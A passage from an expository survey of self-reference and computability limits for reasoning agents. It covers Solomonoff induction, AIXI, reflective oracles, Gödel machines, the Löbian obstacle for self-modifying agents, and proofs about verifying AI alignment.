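1. If it does, the agent knows that program e never prints e. What the agent knows is true, so program e never prints e, which is a contradiction. So program e never prints e.
2. The agent can go through step 1 itself, because it knows that what it knows is true. So it knows that program e never prints e.
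3. Program e prints every number n for which the agent knows A(n), so it prints e. This contradicts step 1.

Step 2 requires the agent to know what program e does and to know that its own knowledge is true. If it is missing either piece of knowledge, the contradiction disappears. Program e never prints e, but the agent doesn't know this.

Reinhardt conjectured that an agent could know both that its knowledge is true and that it is a machine, as long as it did not know which machine. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that this is consistent with all the axioms. His proof was difficult and relied on a detailed analysis of ordinals. According to Alexander's *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), this was because Carlson's machines know that their own knowledge is true.

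### A machine that knows its own code

Alexander showed that the other choice is also possible. His machine knows exactly which program it is, and everything it knows is true, but it does not know that everything it knows is true. The construction has four steps:

1. For each number n, write down a list of axioms that includes E1, E2, E4, the axioms of PA, and the statement that the agent knows A exactly when program n prints A. The list also states that the agent knows each of these axioms. It leaves out E3.
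2. A program can print everything that follows from the list for n, and another program can work out the text of that program from n.
3. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a number n for which program n itself prints exactly what follows from the list for n.
4. For this n, define "the machine knows A" to mean that A follows from the list.

With this definition, every axiom on the list is true, so everything that follows from the list is also true. E3 therefore holds for the machine, even though E3 is not on the list. The machine's knowledge is exactly what one formal system proves, and the machine knows which system it is, so Löb's theorem applies. The machine knows "if I know A, then A is true" only when it already knows A, which makes it modest in Smullyan's sense.

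| | Knows that it is some program | Knows which program it is | Knows that its knowledge is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson's machine | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alexander's machine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ruled out by Reinhardt | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Carlson's machine is probably the better model for someone who thinks that people are machines, because what a person knows is true by the ordinary meaning of "know", and anyone who understands the word knows this. Both results show only that the axioms do not rule out people being machines. The axioms also describe an idealised agent that knows every consequence of what it knows, which no person does.

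Alexander also extended the result to infinitely many machines arranged in an order. If the order has no endless descending chain, each machine can know the exact code of every machine, including itself, and know that everything the machines below it know is true. If the order has an endless descending chain, no such machines exist that also know some basic facts about ordinals. This suggests a difficulty for an agent that must trust the successors it builds, and *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* mentions this difficulty as a possible problem for AI systems that modify themselves.

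### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a theorem about what AI systems can do if people trust them. An AI system, in their definition, takes a problem and either answers it or abstains. They define three properties:

- Accurate: the system never gives a false answer, though it may say "don't know".
- Trusted: everyone in some group of people assumes that the system is accurate.
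- Human-level: the system has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The theorem is that no system has all three properties. In the simplest case, the system A always gives the same response to the same question and never runs forever. People ask it whether programs always stop, and one of them is this program:

```
godel_program():
    if A(godel_program) is "always stops", loop forever
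    otherwise, stop
```

This program is a version of *opposite* from the halting problem, with a tester that is allowed to abstain. If A answered "always stops", the program would loop forever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can prove that the program stops, but A cannot give the correct answer.

The general proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes run forever. It uses a program that takes as input another program P and a record of a possible run of A on P. If the record is valid and ends with the answer "always stops", the program runs P on the same input and returns an output different from P's. Otherwise, it stops. When P is this program itself, a valid record ending in "always stops" would require the program's output to differ from itself, so A has no chance of giving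 that answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning problems and to checking whether a program ever does something harmful. They also prove a version with deadlines: for any limit of T steps, there is a program that doesn't stop within the limit, and anyone who trusts A can give a short proof of this, but A needs almost T steps to reach the same answer.

Another version replaces accuracy with calibration. If A responds "halts" with probability p, the program's chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p. For any calibrated system that never runs forever, there is a program that halts at least 99 per cent of the time but always gets the response "don't know".

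The argument depends heavily on A being "trusted". Without that assumption, people can prove only that if A is accurate, the program always stops, and A may be able to prove this too. To conclude that the program always stops, people need to assume that A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan allow this assumption to rest on tests instead of a proof, but then people have good evidence that the program always stops, not a proof. Putnam's objection to Lucas applies here as well. Panigrahy and Sharan do say that their aim is different from Lucas's and Penrose's, and that the assumption is crucial.

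Trust also has no effect on what A does. If everyone stopped trusting A, people would no longer have this proof, and the program would no longer count against A. A could then become "human-level" without getting any better at reasoning.

In the simplest case, people don't need to trust A. They can run the program, wait for A to answer "don't know", and see the program stop. In the general case, they need another argument, because the program has to stop on infinitely many inputs and nobody can try them all.

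The theorem identifies a real difference between the reasoner that the program consults and other reasoners, whether those are people or machines. People can use the assumption that A is accurate because the program depends on A's answer and not on theirs. A second AI system that assumes A is accurate can solve the problem in the same way. If the program consults a careful mathematician instead of A, the mathematician cannot correctly answer "always stops", but a colleague who trusts the mathematician can.

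## Ideal predictors that no program can match, from 1964

An agent rarely has a proof of what will happen next, so it has to predict the weather, or another agent's next move, from what it has observed. Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for this in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). His predictor considers every program that could have produced the observations and gives shorter programs more weight. It learns any sequence that a program can print, but no program can compute its predictions.

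### Solomonoff's predictor

Suppose the observations form a string of 0s and 1s. Take a universal machine, which can run any program, and choose the bits of its program by tossing a coin. A particular program of length n comes up with probability 2^(−n). Let M(x) be the probability that the machine's output starts with the string x. To find M(x), we add up 2^(−length) for every program whose output starts with x. (Each program in the sum ends at the last bit the machine reads before it finishes printing x. No program is then the beginning of another, and the total never exceeds 1.)

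After the string x, the predictor's probability that the next digit is 1 is

M(x1) / M(x),

where x1 is x followed by a 1. For example, suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs fit them. One is 10 bits long and prints 010101… forever. The other is 14 bits long and prints 0101 followed by endless 1s. The shorter program has 2⁴ = 16 times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives a probability of 16/17, or about 94 per cent, to a 0. If a 0 does come next, the longer program drops out. In reality infinitely many programs fit any finite string, and the predictor uses all of them.

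Solomonoff acknowledged in 1964 that he had few rigorous results, but he later proved that the predictions converge on the right ones. The argument is short when the data involve no chance. Suppose a program of length n prints the whole sequence. This program alone contributes 2^(−n) to M(x), so M(x) never falls below that value, no matter how many digits of the sequence are in x. But whenever the predictor gives the correct next digit a probability of one half or less, M(x) falls by at least half. Since M(x) starts at 1 or less, this can happen at most n times. If the shortest program for the sequence is 100 bits long, the predictor makes at most 100 such mistakes, even though the sequence never ends.

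The weights depend on the choice of universal machine, just as the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to every program, because one machine can run a translator for the other. The extra bits hardly matter over an infinite sequence, but they can matter a lot when there is little data.

### Uncomputable, but approachable

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give a short proof that M is uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute M. We could then write another program that computes, at each step, M's probability that the next digit is 1, and prints 0 if this is more than one half and 1 otherwise. M would give every digit of this sequence a probability of one half or less. But if a program of length n prints the sequence, M can give a digit a probability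 that low at most n times, so no program can compute M.

A program can still approach M from below. It runs all programs in rounds, a little longer each time, and adds 2^(−length) to a running total whenever one of them has printed x. The total rises towards M(x) without ever exceeding it, but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is. A 10-bit program that has printed nothing for a billion steps might print x on the next step and add about 0.001 to the total.

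A prediction is the ratio of two such totals, so its estimates can fall as well as rise, but they still converge. Functions are called limit computable when a program can approximate them this way, with no indication of how close each estimate is. A halting oracle would provide that information, because one could ask it whether a running total ever exceeds 0.3, then 0.31, and so on.

A small change to the definition can make the predictor not even limit computable. Some programs print x and then get stuck, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. Rescaling them fixes this and leaves the predictor limit computable. Another fix is to exclude every program that prints only finitely many digits, but Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines the result is not limit computable. This exclusion requires knowing which programs print forever, which is Turing's original problem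 about circle-free machines and is harder than the halting problem.

### The sequence that defeats a predictor

Legg showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that the construction that rules out a program for M also defeats every computable predictor. A computable predictor is a program that takes the digits so far and always outputs a guess at the next one. We print the opposite of its first guess, then the opposite of its guess after seeing that digit, and so on. This sequence is computable because the predictor is a program, and the predictor gets every digit wrong.

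For example, one predictor guesses whichever digit has come up more often so far, or 0 if there is a tie. It first guesses 0, so the sequence that defeats it starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0. The digits are now tied, so the same two steps repeat and produce 101010…, an alternating sequence that is easy to continue.

We can also defeat a predictor that gives probabilities. We estimate, to within 0.01, the probability it gives that the next digit is 1, then print whichever digit looks less likely. The predictor never gives the correct digit a probability above 0.51, so it does at best slightly better than a coin toss.

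As with *opposite* in the halting problem, no single computable sequence defeats every predictor. Any computable sequence has a perfect predictor, which runs the program that prints the sequence and reads off the next digit. There is also a sequence whose digits are the opposite of those Solomonoff's predictor gives, but no program can print it.

### Strong predictors that nobody can prove strong

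Legg then asked whether a program could at least predict all the simple sequences. He measured the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program for it. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. We call a predictor "n-strong" if it learns every computable sequence of complexity n or less.

An n-strong predictor exists for every n. Let h be the number of programs of length n or less that print digits forever. The predictor stores h in its text. After seeing k digits, it runs all programs of length n or less until h of them have each printed at least k + 1 digits. It then copies the next digit from the first of these that agrees with the data. As k grows, programs that print only finitely many digits eventually fall short of k + 1, leaving exactly the h programs that print forever. The data eventually rule out any of these that print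 a different sequence. Storing h takes about n bits, so the predictor's complexity is only slightly more than n.

An n-strong predictor cannot have complexity far below n. Every predictor gets every digit of some sequence wrong. A program can generate that sequence by running the predictor and reversing each guess, so the program is only slightly longer than the predictor. If the predictor's complexity were far below n, the sequence's complexity would also be below n, and an n-strong predictor would have to learn it. This predictor gets every digit wrong, so it is not n-strong.

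Unprovability follows from this lower bound. Take any consistent formal system F strong enough to carry out the reasoning above, and consider a program that does the following:

1. Go through all the proofs in F, one by one.
2. Stop at the first proof of a statement of the form "predictor p is n-strong".
3. Output p.

The only part of this program that depends on n is the number n itself, which takes about log n bits to write down. If the search succeeded, p would have a complexity of about log n plus a constant. But every n-strong predictor has a complexity of at least about n. For large n these can't both be true, and F could prove this, so F would contradict itself. The search therefore never succeeds. Beyond some value of n, infinitely many predictors are n-strong, but F cannot prove that any particular one is. Legg estimates that this value is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of F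 and of the universal machine.

Legg concludes that mathematics cannot be used to discover very powerful predictors, but this limit is relative to a formal system. If we add the true value of h to F as an axiom, F can prove that the predictor with h in its text is n-strong. The axiom contains about n bits of information, and no program can work out the right one for every n, because that would give a short program for n-strong predictors. The true values of the busy beaver function have the same drawback when used as axioms.

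Legg's paper also shows, more encouragingly, that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, reaches the nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps. After seeing n digits, the predictor runs every program of length n or less for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next digit using the first program that matches the digits so far. For the 300th digit, the limit of 2^n steps is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore ones that nobody could compute in practice. The short predictor is also far too slow to use, but it is easy to prove what it can do.

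### AIXI

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Marcus Hutter, 2000) turns Solomonoff's predictor into an agent called AIXI. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards, so each one describes a possible world. AIXI weights them by 2^(−length), drops the ones that contradict its experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

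Suppose two worlds remain, and the first has three times the weight of the second. In the first, going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns nothing. In the second, going left earns nothing and going right earns 2. The expected reward is 0.75 for left and 0.5 for right, so AIXI goes left. If more cycles follow, AIXI also has to consider what it could learn from each action and how it would then act. With two possible actions and two possible responses per cycle, looking ten cycles ahead involves about a million histories for every world.

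AIXI is even less computable than Solomonoff's predictor. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI, as usually defined, is not limit computable. One obstacle is that when two actions have exactly the same value, successive estimates may alternate between them, so the choice never settles. A version that accepts any action whose value is within a small margin of the best is limit computable.

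### A world with another AIXI in it

AIXI's hypotheses include only computable worlds. If its world contains a second AIXI, the first one's observations depend on the second's actions, which no program can compute. The true world is therefore not among the first agent's hypotheses, so the guarantee that its predictions converge does not apply. AIXI has the same problem with any world that includes AIXI itself, so the theory treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on.

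Economists had already met this problem in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and choose the best strategy given their beliefs about each other. They proved that if each player's beliefs give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also includes the best strategies for players who are uncertain which member of the class they face. Hutter listed it in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009).

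Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play repeatedly, and take the strategies "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", one for each t, along with the version that defects only after the other player does. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, the best response is also in the class. But if we add "copy the other player's last move", the best response may no longer be in the class, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*.

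The diagonal argument proves that no computable player can learn to predict every computable strategy. As with the halting problem, giving every program a halting oracle doesn't remove the limit, because no player with that oracle can learn to predict every strategy that is computable with it.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way to avoid this endless climb. Their oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question names a program and a number p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. For programs that always stop and output 0 or 1, the rules are:

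| Actual probability that the program outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| More than p | Always yes |
| Less than p | Always no |
| Exactly p | Yes or no, at random |

In the last case, the rules allow any probability of answering yes. This freedom is what prevents a contradiction. Consider a program that asks about itself and does the opposite:

```
contrary():
    ask: does contrary output 1 with probability above 1/2?
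    if yes, output 0
    if no, output 1
```

Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The program outputs 1 when the answer is no, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q is more than 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes, so q is 1. But then 1 − q is 0.
- If 1 − q is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer no, so q is 0. But then 1 − q is 1.

The only remaining possibility is that 1 − q is exactly 1/2. So q is also 1/2, and the program outputs a 1 half the time.

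Suppose a program is designed to contradict the oracle by asking it the same question twice, then outputting 0 if both answers are yes and 1 otherwise. The oracle's answers are independent and each is yes with probability q, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q². By the same reasoning, this must be 1/2, so the oracle answers yes about 71 per cent of the time, and the rules still hold.

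Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows these rules for all programs at once. They do this by finding a fixed point, as with published forecasts that come true. A program with a reflective oracle gets only yes-or-no answers, never an exact probability, and the random answers at the boundary smooth out the jumps that can defeat an exact forecast. By asking about 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on, a program can calculate its own probability of outputting 1 to any accuracy, but it can't determine which output it will give this time.

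An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anybody. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(expected reward of action 1 − expected reward of action 0 + 1) / 2,

with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above one half and follows the answer. It never runs the program, so two agents can ask about each other without getting stuck in an endless loop.

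In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If either player favored one side, the other would exploit it, and the first would then want to change. Players who reason with a reflective oracle must each show heads exactly half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that leads them to play it.

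### Where the oracle stands among uncomputable things

A reflective oracle is uncomputable. If a program could calculate the oracle's probability of answering yes, another program could calculate that probability for a question about itself and do the opposite. This resembles the argument about *contrary*, but *contrary* behaves randomly because it asks the oracle, while this program would calculate the probability and involve no randomness. The oracle would therefore have to give a definite answer about it, and that answer would be wrong.

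Even so, Leike and colleagues prove that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. Their search builds a table of answers. At stage k, the table gives a probability of answering yes to each of the first k questions, rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). The search runs the programs in those questions for k steps, using the table in place of the oracle, and checks whether any result breaks the rules. If one does, it goes back and tries another table. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the search eventually stops revising it, and the tables converge on a reflective oracle. But no one watching the search can tell whether an entry will change again.

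They also prove that this oracle cannot solve the halting problem, even though it answers questions about programs. When a program might run forever, the oracle can count the probability that it never stops toward either output. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and never stops with probability 0.2, the oracle can answer as if the probability of a 1 were anything from 0.3 to 0.5. Its answers therefore do not reveal whether the program stops.

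### Learning to play against equals

To solve the grain of truth problem, Leike and colleagues consider every world that a program with a fixed reflective oracle can simulate. A program with the same oracle can compute an agent that weights all these worlds and chooses the best action. A world that contains several such agents is therefore also one of these worlds, so each agent's hypotheses include the truth.

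This does not guarantee that the agents learn to play well. Suppose two of them play matching pennies without knowing the game. The player who wins on a match repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could do better by changing its routine, but their initial beliefs can make each nearly certain that any change would lead to zero reward forever. Neither tries a change, so neither learns that this belief is false.

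An agent that explores more can escape this trap. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as if it were true for a while before picking again. Leike and colleagues prove that in any computable game where all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing within a small margin of its best response approaches 1. The strategies are limit computable.

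*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2016 paper, notes that the earlier paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and use no artificial exploration. The new paper supplies the proof. It also shows that the class of strategies contains every computable strategy and some uncomputable ones, all of them limit-computable.

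Earlier impossibility theorems had made such a class look unlikely. John Nachbar had shown that, for a wide range of repeated games, no class can meet four reasonable-sounding conditions at once. Wyeth and colleagues explain that their class fails one of them. Roughly, that condition requires that for every randomised strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy whose every move the randomised one makes with at least some fixed probability. A strategy that consults the oracle can lack such a counterpart. As with *contrary*, the solution depends on randomness that no deterministic strategy in the class can reproduce.

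### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI plans by searching through everything it could do later. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces most of this search with self-prediction. Self-AIXI treats its own past actions as data and learns to predict what it will do next. It then chooses the present action with the highest expected reward, assuming it acts as predicted afterwards. The choice improves slightly on what it would otherwise have done, and becomes new data about how it behaves. In experiments with computable approximations, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

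Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's hypotheses about itself include its actual way of choosing actions. Satisfying this assumption is another grain of truth problem, which Catt and colleagues left open and Wyeth and colleagues solved with reflective oracles. The second is a technical condition that roughly limits how badly the agent may do after actions it would not normally take. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition, but according to Wyeth and colleagues nobody has proved it for any choice of hypotheses.

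Self-AIXI keeps its predictions about itself separate from its predictions about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Each hypothesis its agent considers describes a whole universe, including the agent, so what the agent does can be evidence about what others will do. This matters most when the others are similar to it.

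Suppose the agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. If the agent is 90 per cent sure that its copy will make the same choice, it expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.3 from defecting, so it cooperates. Classical game theory recommends defecting, because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does. Philosophers disagree about which reasoning is right. Meulemans and colleagues think an agent that is part of the world it predicts can rationally treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do.

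If such agents have a grain of truth, they provably approach a state in which each one's behaviour is nearly the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. Reflective oracles make it possible to construct agents that have a grain of truth and whose hypotheses include every computable universe. These agents expect some similarity between agents from the start because they use Solomonoff's weighting, which favours shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, since one program can serve for both.

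The theorems about several agents also require all of them to use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for independent players, though they think it makes sense when a single agent uses one oracle to model both itself and its surroundings. If two agents each ran their own search to approximate an oracle, they would have to start their searches the same way to converge on the same oracle, and neither could tell when its answers had become accurate enough to act on.

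## Agents that rewrite themselves, from 2003

AIXI and its variants learn about the world, but their programs never change. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that can replace any part of its own program, but only after proving that the change is worth making. Such an agent has to reason about what its future self will do, and ten years later two researchers showed that Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this reasoning.

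### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs. One acts in the world, using any learning method. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the machine's own initial software. That software can contain its own description for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

The machine searches for a replacement program together with a proof of a "target theorem", which states that switching to the replacement now gives a higher expected total reward than continuing with the present program. Once it has the proof, it switches. The replacement can overwrite all of the original software, including the part that searches for proofs.

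Suppose the first program begins with a very long set-up phase, and the machine gets a reward from the environment every time it presses a lever. There is then a short proof that the machine should skip the set-up and start pressing.

"Carrying on with the present program" includes continuing the search and adopting whatever it finds later, so the machine does not take a small improvement when waiting would be worth more. If switching now is worth 10 and another day of searching would lead to a switch worth 50, the target theorem for switching now is false, and the machine waits. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is globally optimal if its axioms are consistent. In general, the axioms must also be sound for this to follow, because a consistent system can prove a false target theorem.

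The machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber concedes that, on an extreme reading of Rice's theorem, only trivial improvements may be provable. He replies that the theorem is about infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited lifetime encounters only finitely many events.

One of his examples, doubling the speed of part of the proof search, raises a different problem. He suggests that the value of this change may be easy to prove. But finding proofs sooner helps only if they lead to good changes, so the machine has to know that what it proves is true.

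### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, and named it the Löbian obstacle. By Löb's theorem, a system T proves "if T proves S, then S" only when it already proves S.

An agent that builds a successor more capable than itself can't list everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would be no cleverer than the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, according to MIRI's research agenda. The agent therefore has to approve its successor on general grounds.

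Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build agent B, which will follow the same rule and use the same system. A doesn't know which actions B will take, only that B will first prove in T that each one is safe. A needs to know that the actions will in fact be safe. When A acts on a theorem of T itself, it has the proof of that theorem. For an action x that it hasn't examined, it would need to prove "if T proves that x is safe, then x is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can do this in T only if T already proves that x is safe.

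If A could prove this conditional for every x, T would prove that every action is safe, including obviously harmful ones. So A has to reject B, although the two reason in exactly the same way. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, notes that most agents of this kind with a strict safety rule would want to destroy themselves, because they can't prove they will be safe in the future.

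The problem arises even if nobody builds a successor. An agent that proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later knows only that it once had a proof, so it has to prove the theorem again before acting on it.

Agent A can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Let T₁ be PA plus the principle that whatever PA proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same principle about T₁, and so on.

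| Agent | Its system | Strongest system in the series it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | T₃ | T₂ |
| B | T₂ | T₁ |
| C | T₁ | PA |
| D | PA | None |

Each generation can prove less than the one before. C can prove that PA is consistent, for example, but D can't. Starting with a stronger system makes the chain longer, but it still ends eventually, as every decreasing sequence of ordinals does. An agent whose system combines T₁, T₂, T₃ and all the rest still has to choose a particular one for its successor. If it chooses the millionth, that leaves a million further generations.

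### Chains of trust that never run out

If every system in an endless chain declared the next one sound, they would all be inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Herreshoff's waterfall construction adds a condition. In outline, the system at step n declares the system at step n + 1 sound if no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Each agent can check this for its own n. If ZFC is consistent, the check always succeeds, so every agent in the chain can trust the next.

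The waterfall is consistent if ZFC is. ZFC can prove that if ZFC were inconsistent, the condition would fail from some step on, so the chain of trust would be finite and every system in it would be sound. If the first system contained a contradiction, ZFC could verify it and so prove that the chain is not finite, and therefore that ZFC is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZFC can't prove its own consistency.

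But an argument like Löb's shows that every system in the waterfall proves that ZFC is inconsistent. In effect, every agent falsely expects the chain to end somewhere, and this can keep the agents from reaching their goal. Suppose they want somebody to press a button at some point. Each agent reasons that its successor will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job to the successor, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call this the procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They show that naive designs in their model run into either this paradox or the Löbian obstacle.

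A variant called the consistency waterfall avoids both. Each agent trusts only that the next system is consistent, which is enough for goals such as "this plan never does harm". If the successor's system proved that statement and it was false, a finite calculation would reveal the harm, so the system could also prove the opposite and would be inconsistent. Consistency is not enough for "somebody will press the button", because a consistent system can prove that something will happen when it never does. An agent that trusts only its successor's consistency therefore can't leave the button to it. The agent also can never trust an exact copy of itself, only the next version in the chain, so it has to keep rewriting itself.

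Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same system. The system has a symbol κ for a whole number whose value no axiom specifies, and when an agent knows that the system proves something about κ, it may conclude the same thing about κ − 1. Suppose each agent acts only if it can prove that no harm will follow for κ steps. A can then conclude that B will cause no harm for κ − 1 steps. A's own step brings the total to κ, as A's rule requires. B can approve C in the same way, and so on.

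The guarantee covers only κ steps, and no agent knows how many that is. The trust also applies only to later decisions. If an agent sees that a copy of itself has already worked through the same decision and chosen x, it can't choose x for that reason alone. *Vingean Reflection* lists this as a defect, but one commenter there thinks the agent is right not to rely on the copy, because some version of the agent should have done the checking instead of "passing the buck".

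### Acting on what is assertible

The mathematician Nik Weaver kept Löb's theorem and changed the rule for acting. His *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds the term "assertible" to a formal system. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect justification for it. The system can prove that everything it proves is assertible by going through any proof line by line, since the axioms are assertible and the rules preserve assertibility. The system lacks the principle "if S is assertible, then S", so it never reaches the conclusion that Löb's theorem rules out.

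Weaver then adds a rule that if S permits an action, so does "S is assertible". An agent that reads a theorem in its notebook knows that the theorem is provable and therefore assertible, so the agent can act on it. It can also act on theorems reported by an assistant that uses the same system.

The agent acts on statements that it can't conclude are true, so its designers need their own reasons to trust them. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement or proves that such a statement is assertible. This guarantee can fail if the axioms are unsound. For example, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but Weaver's method turns it into a system that proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The agent also has to give up the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

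Weaver's rule doesn't let A hand over control to B, because A would have to approve all of B's future judgements at once. He therefore gives the agents standards of different depths. One agent requires only that success is assertible, another that it is assertible that success is assertible, and so on. A's standard has to be one level deeper than B's, B's one level deeper than C's, and so on, so the depths are unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, .... Whole numbers can't decrease forever, but any finite part of the list is possible, so the axioms don't contradict each other. This is close to parametric polymorphism, and Weaver doubts that the problem as stated has a more ordinary solution. His simpler suggestion is to let B prove theorems and leave all the actions to A.

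Another remedy, from *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), lets an agent believe something without believing that it believes it. This removes one of the conditions for Löb's theorem, so the agent can believe that it is consistent, but it knows less about its own beliefs.

### Proving consistency one case at a time

The logician Sergei Artemov disputes that the second incompleteness theorem prevents PA from proving its own consistency. In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) he argues that the single statement Con(PA) distorts the original idea, which was a series of claims: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) defines a proof of such a series as a combination of two finite things:

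- a selector, which is a program that takes any n and outputs a PA proof of the claim about n
- a verifier, which is a PA proof that the selector works for every n

PA has both for its own consistency.

Weaver describes an easy way to get them and credits it to Feferman. The selector checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the selector writes out this check as a proof. If it does, the selector uses that proof of 0 = 1 to derive the claim that n codes no such proof, since a contradiction implies everything. PA can verify that, for every n, one of these two methods works. But the same procedure would work equally well for an inconsistent system, so it provides no evidence of consistency. Artemov's own selector does more, because it proves that every line of proof n is true. It uses a definition of truth that can be expressed in arithmetic and covers only statements up to a certain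 complexity.

*Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) shows that PA can also prove the consistency of infinitely many stronger sound systems by this method, and it describes a firm upper limit. It also notes that some of these selectors may not be the kind Artemov has in mind.

A has to approve B before B has proved anything, so it needs one statement that covers every proof B might find. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) notes that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, so they don't give A that statement. A can apply a selector to a particular proof once it has that proof, but by then it could just check the proof line by line. A's designers could give it a rule, much like Weaver's, that lets it act on the general claim once it has a selector proof. The second theorem doesn't rule this out, but A's trust in B would then come from A's designers and not from anything A had proved.

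### Testing all successors or checking one

The Löbian obstacle concerns what an agent can prove about a successor that reasons as it does, whereas Rice's theorem rules out a test that sorts all possible successors into safe and unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that limits of this kind apply both to verifying a fixed system and to verifying that a certified safety property will still hold once the system starts to modify itself.

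No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever output a number above 100. But an agent that wants a successor that never does so can build one without such a test. It can take any program and add a final step that replaces any output above 100 with 100. The result obviously meets the condition, whatever the original program does.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make this argument for AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy some given standard. But people can build models from a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned, which gives an endless list of models with proofs. Melo and colleagues also want every model to be certain to halt. Halting isn't enough by itself, because some questions about programs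 remain undecidable even when every program halts. The proofs are what establish that the models are aligned, and they are only as good as the standard they use.

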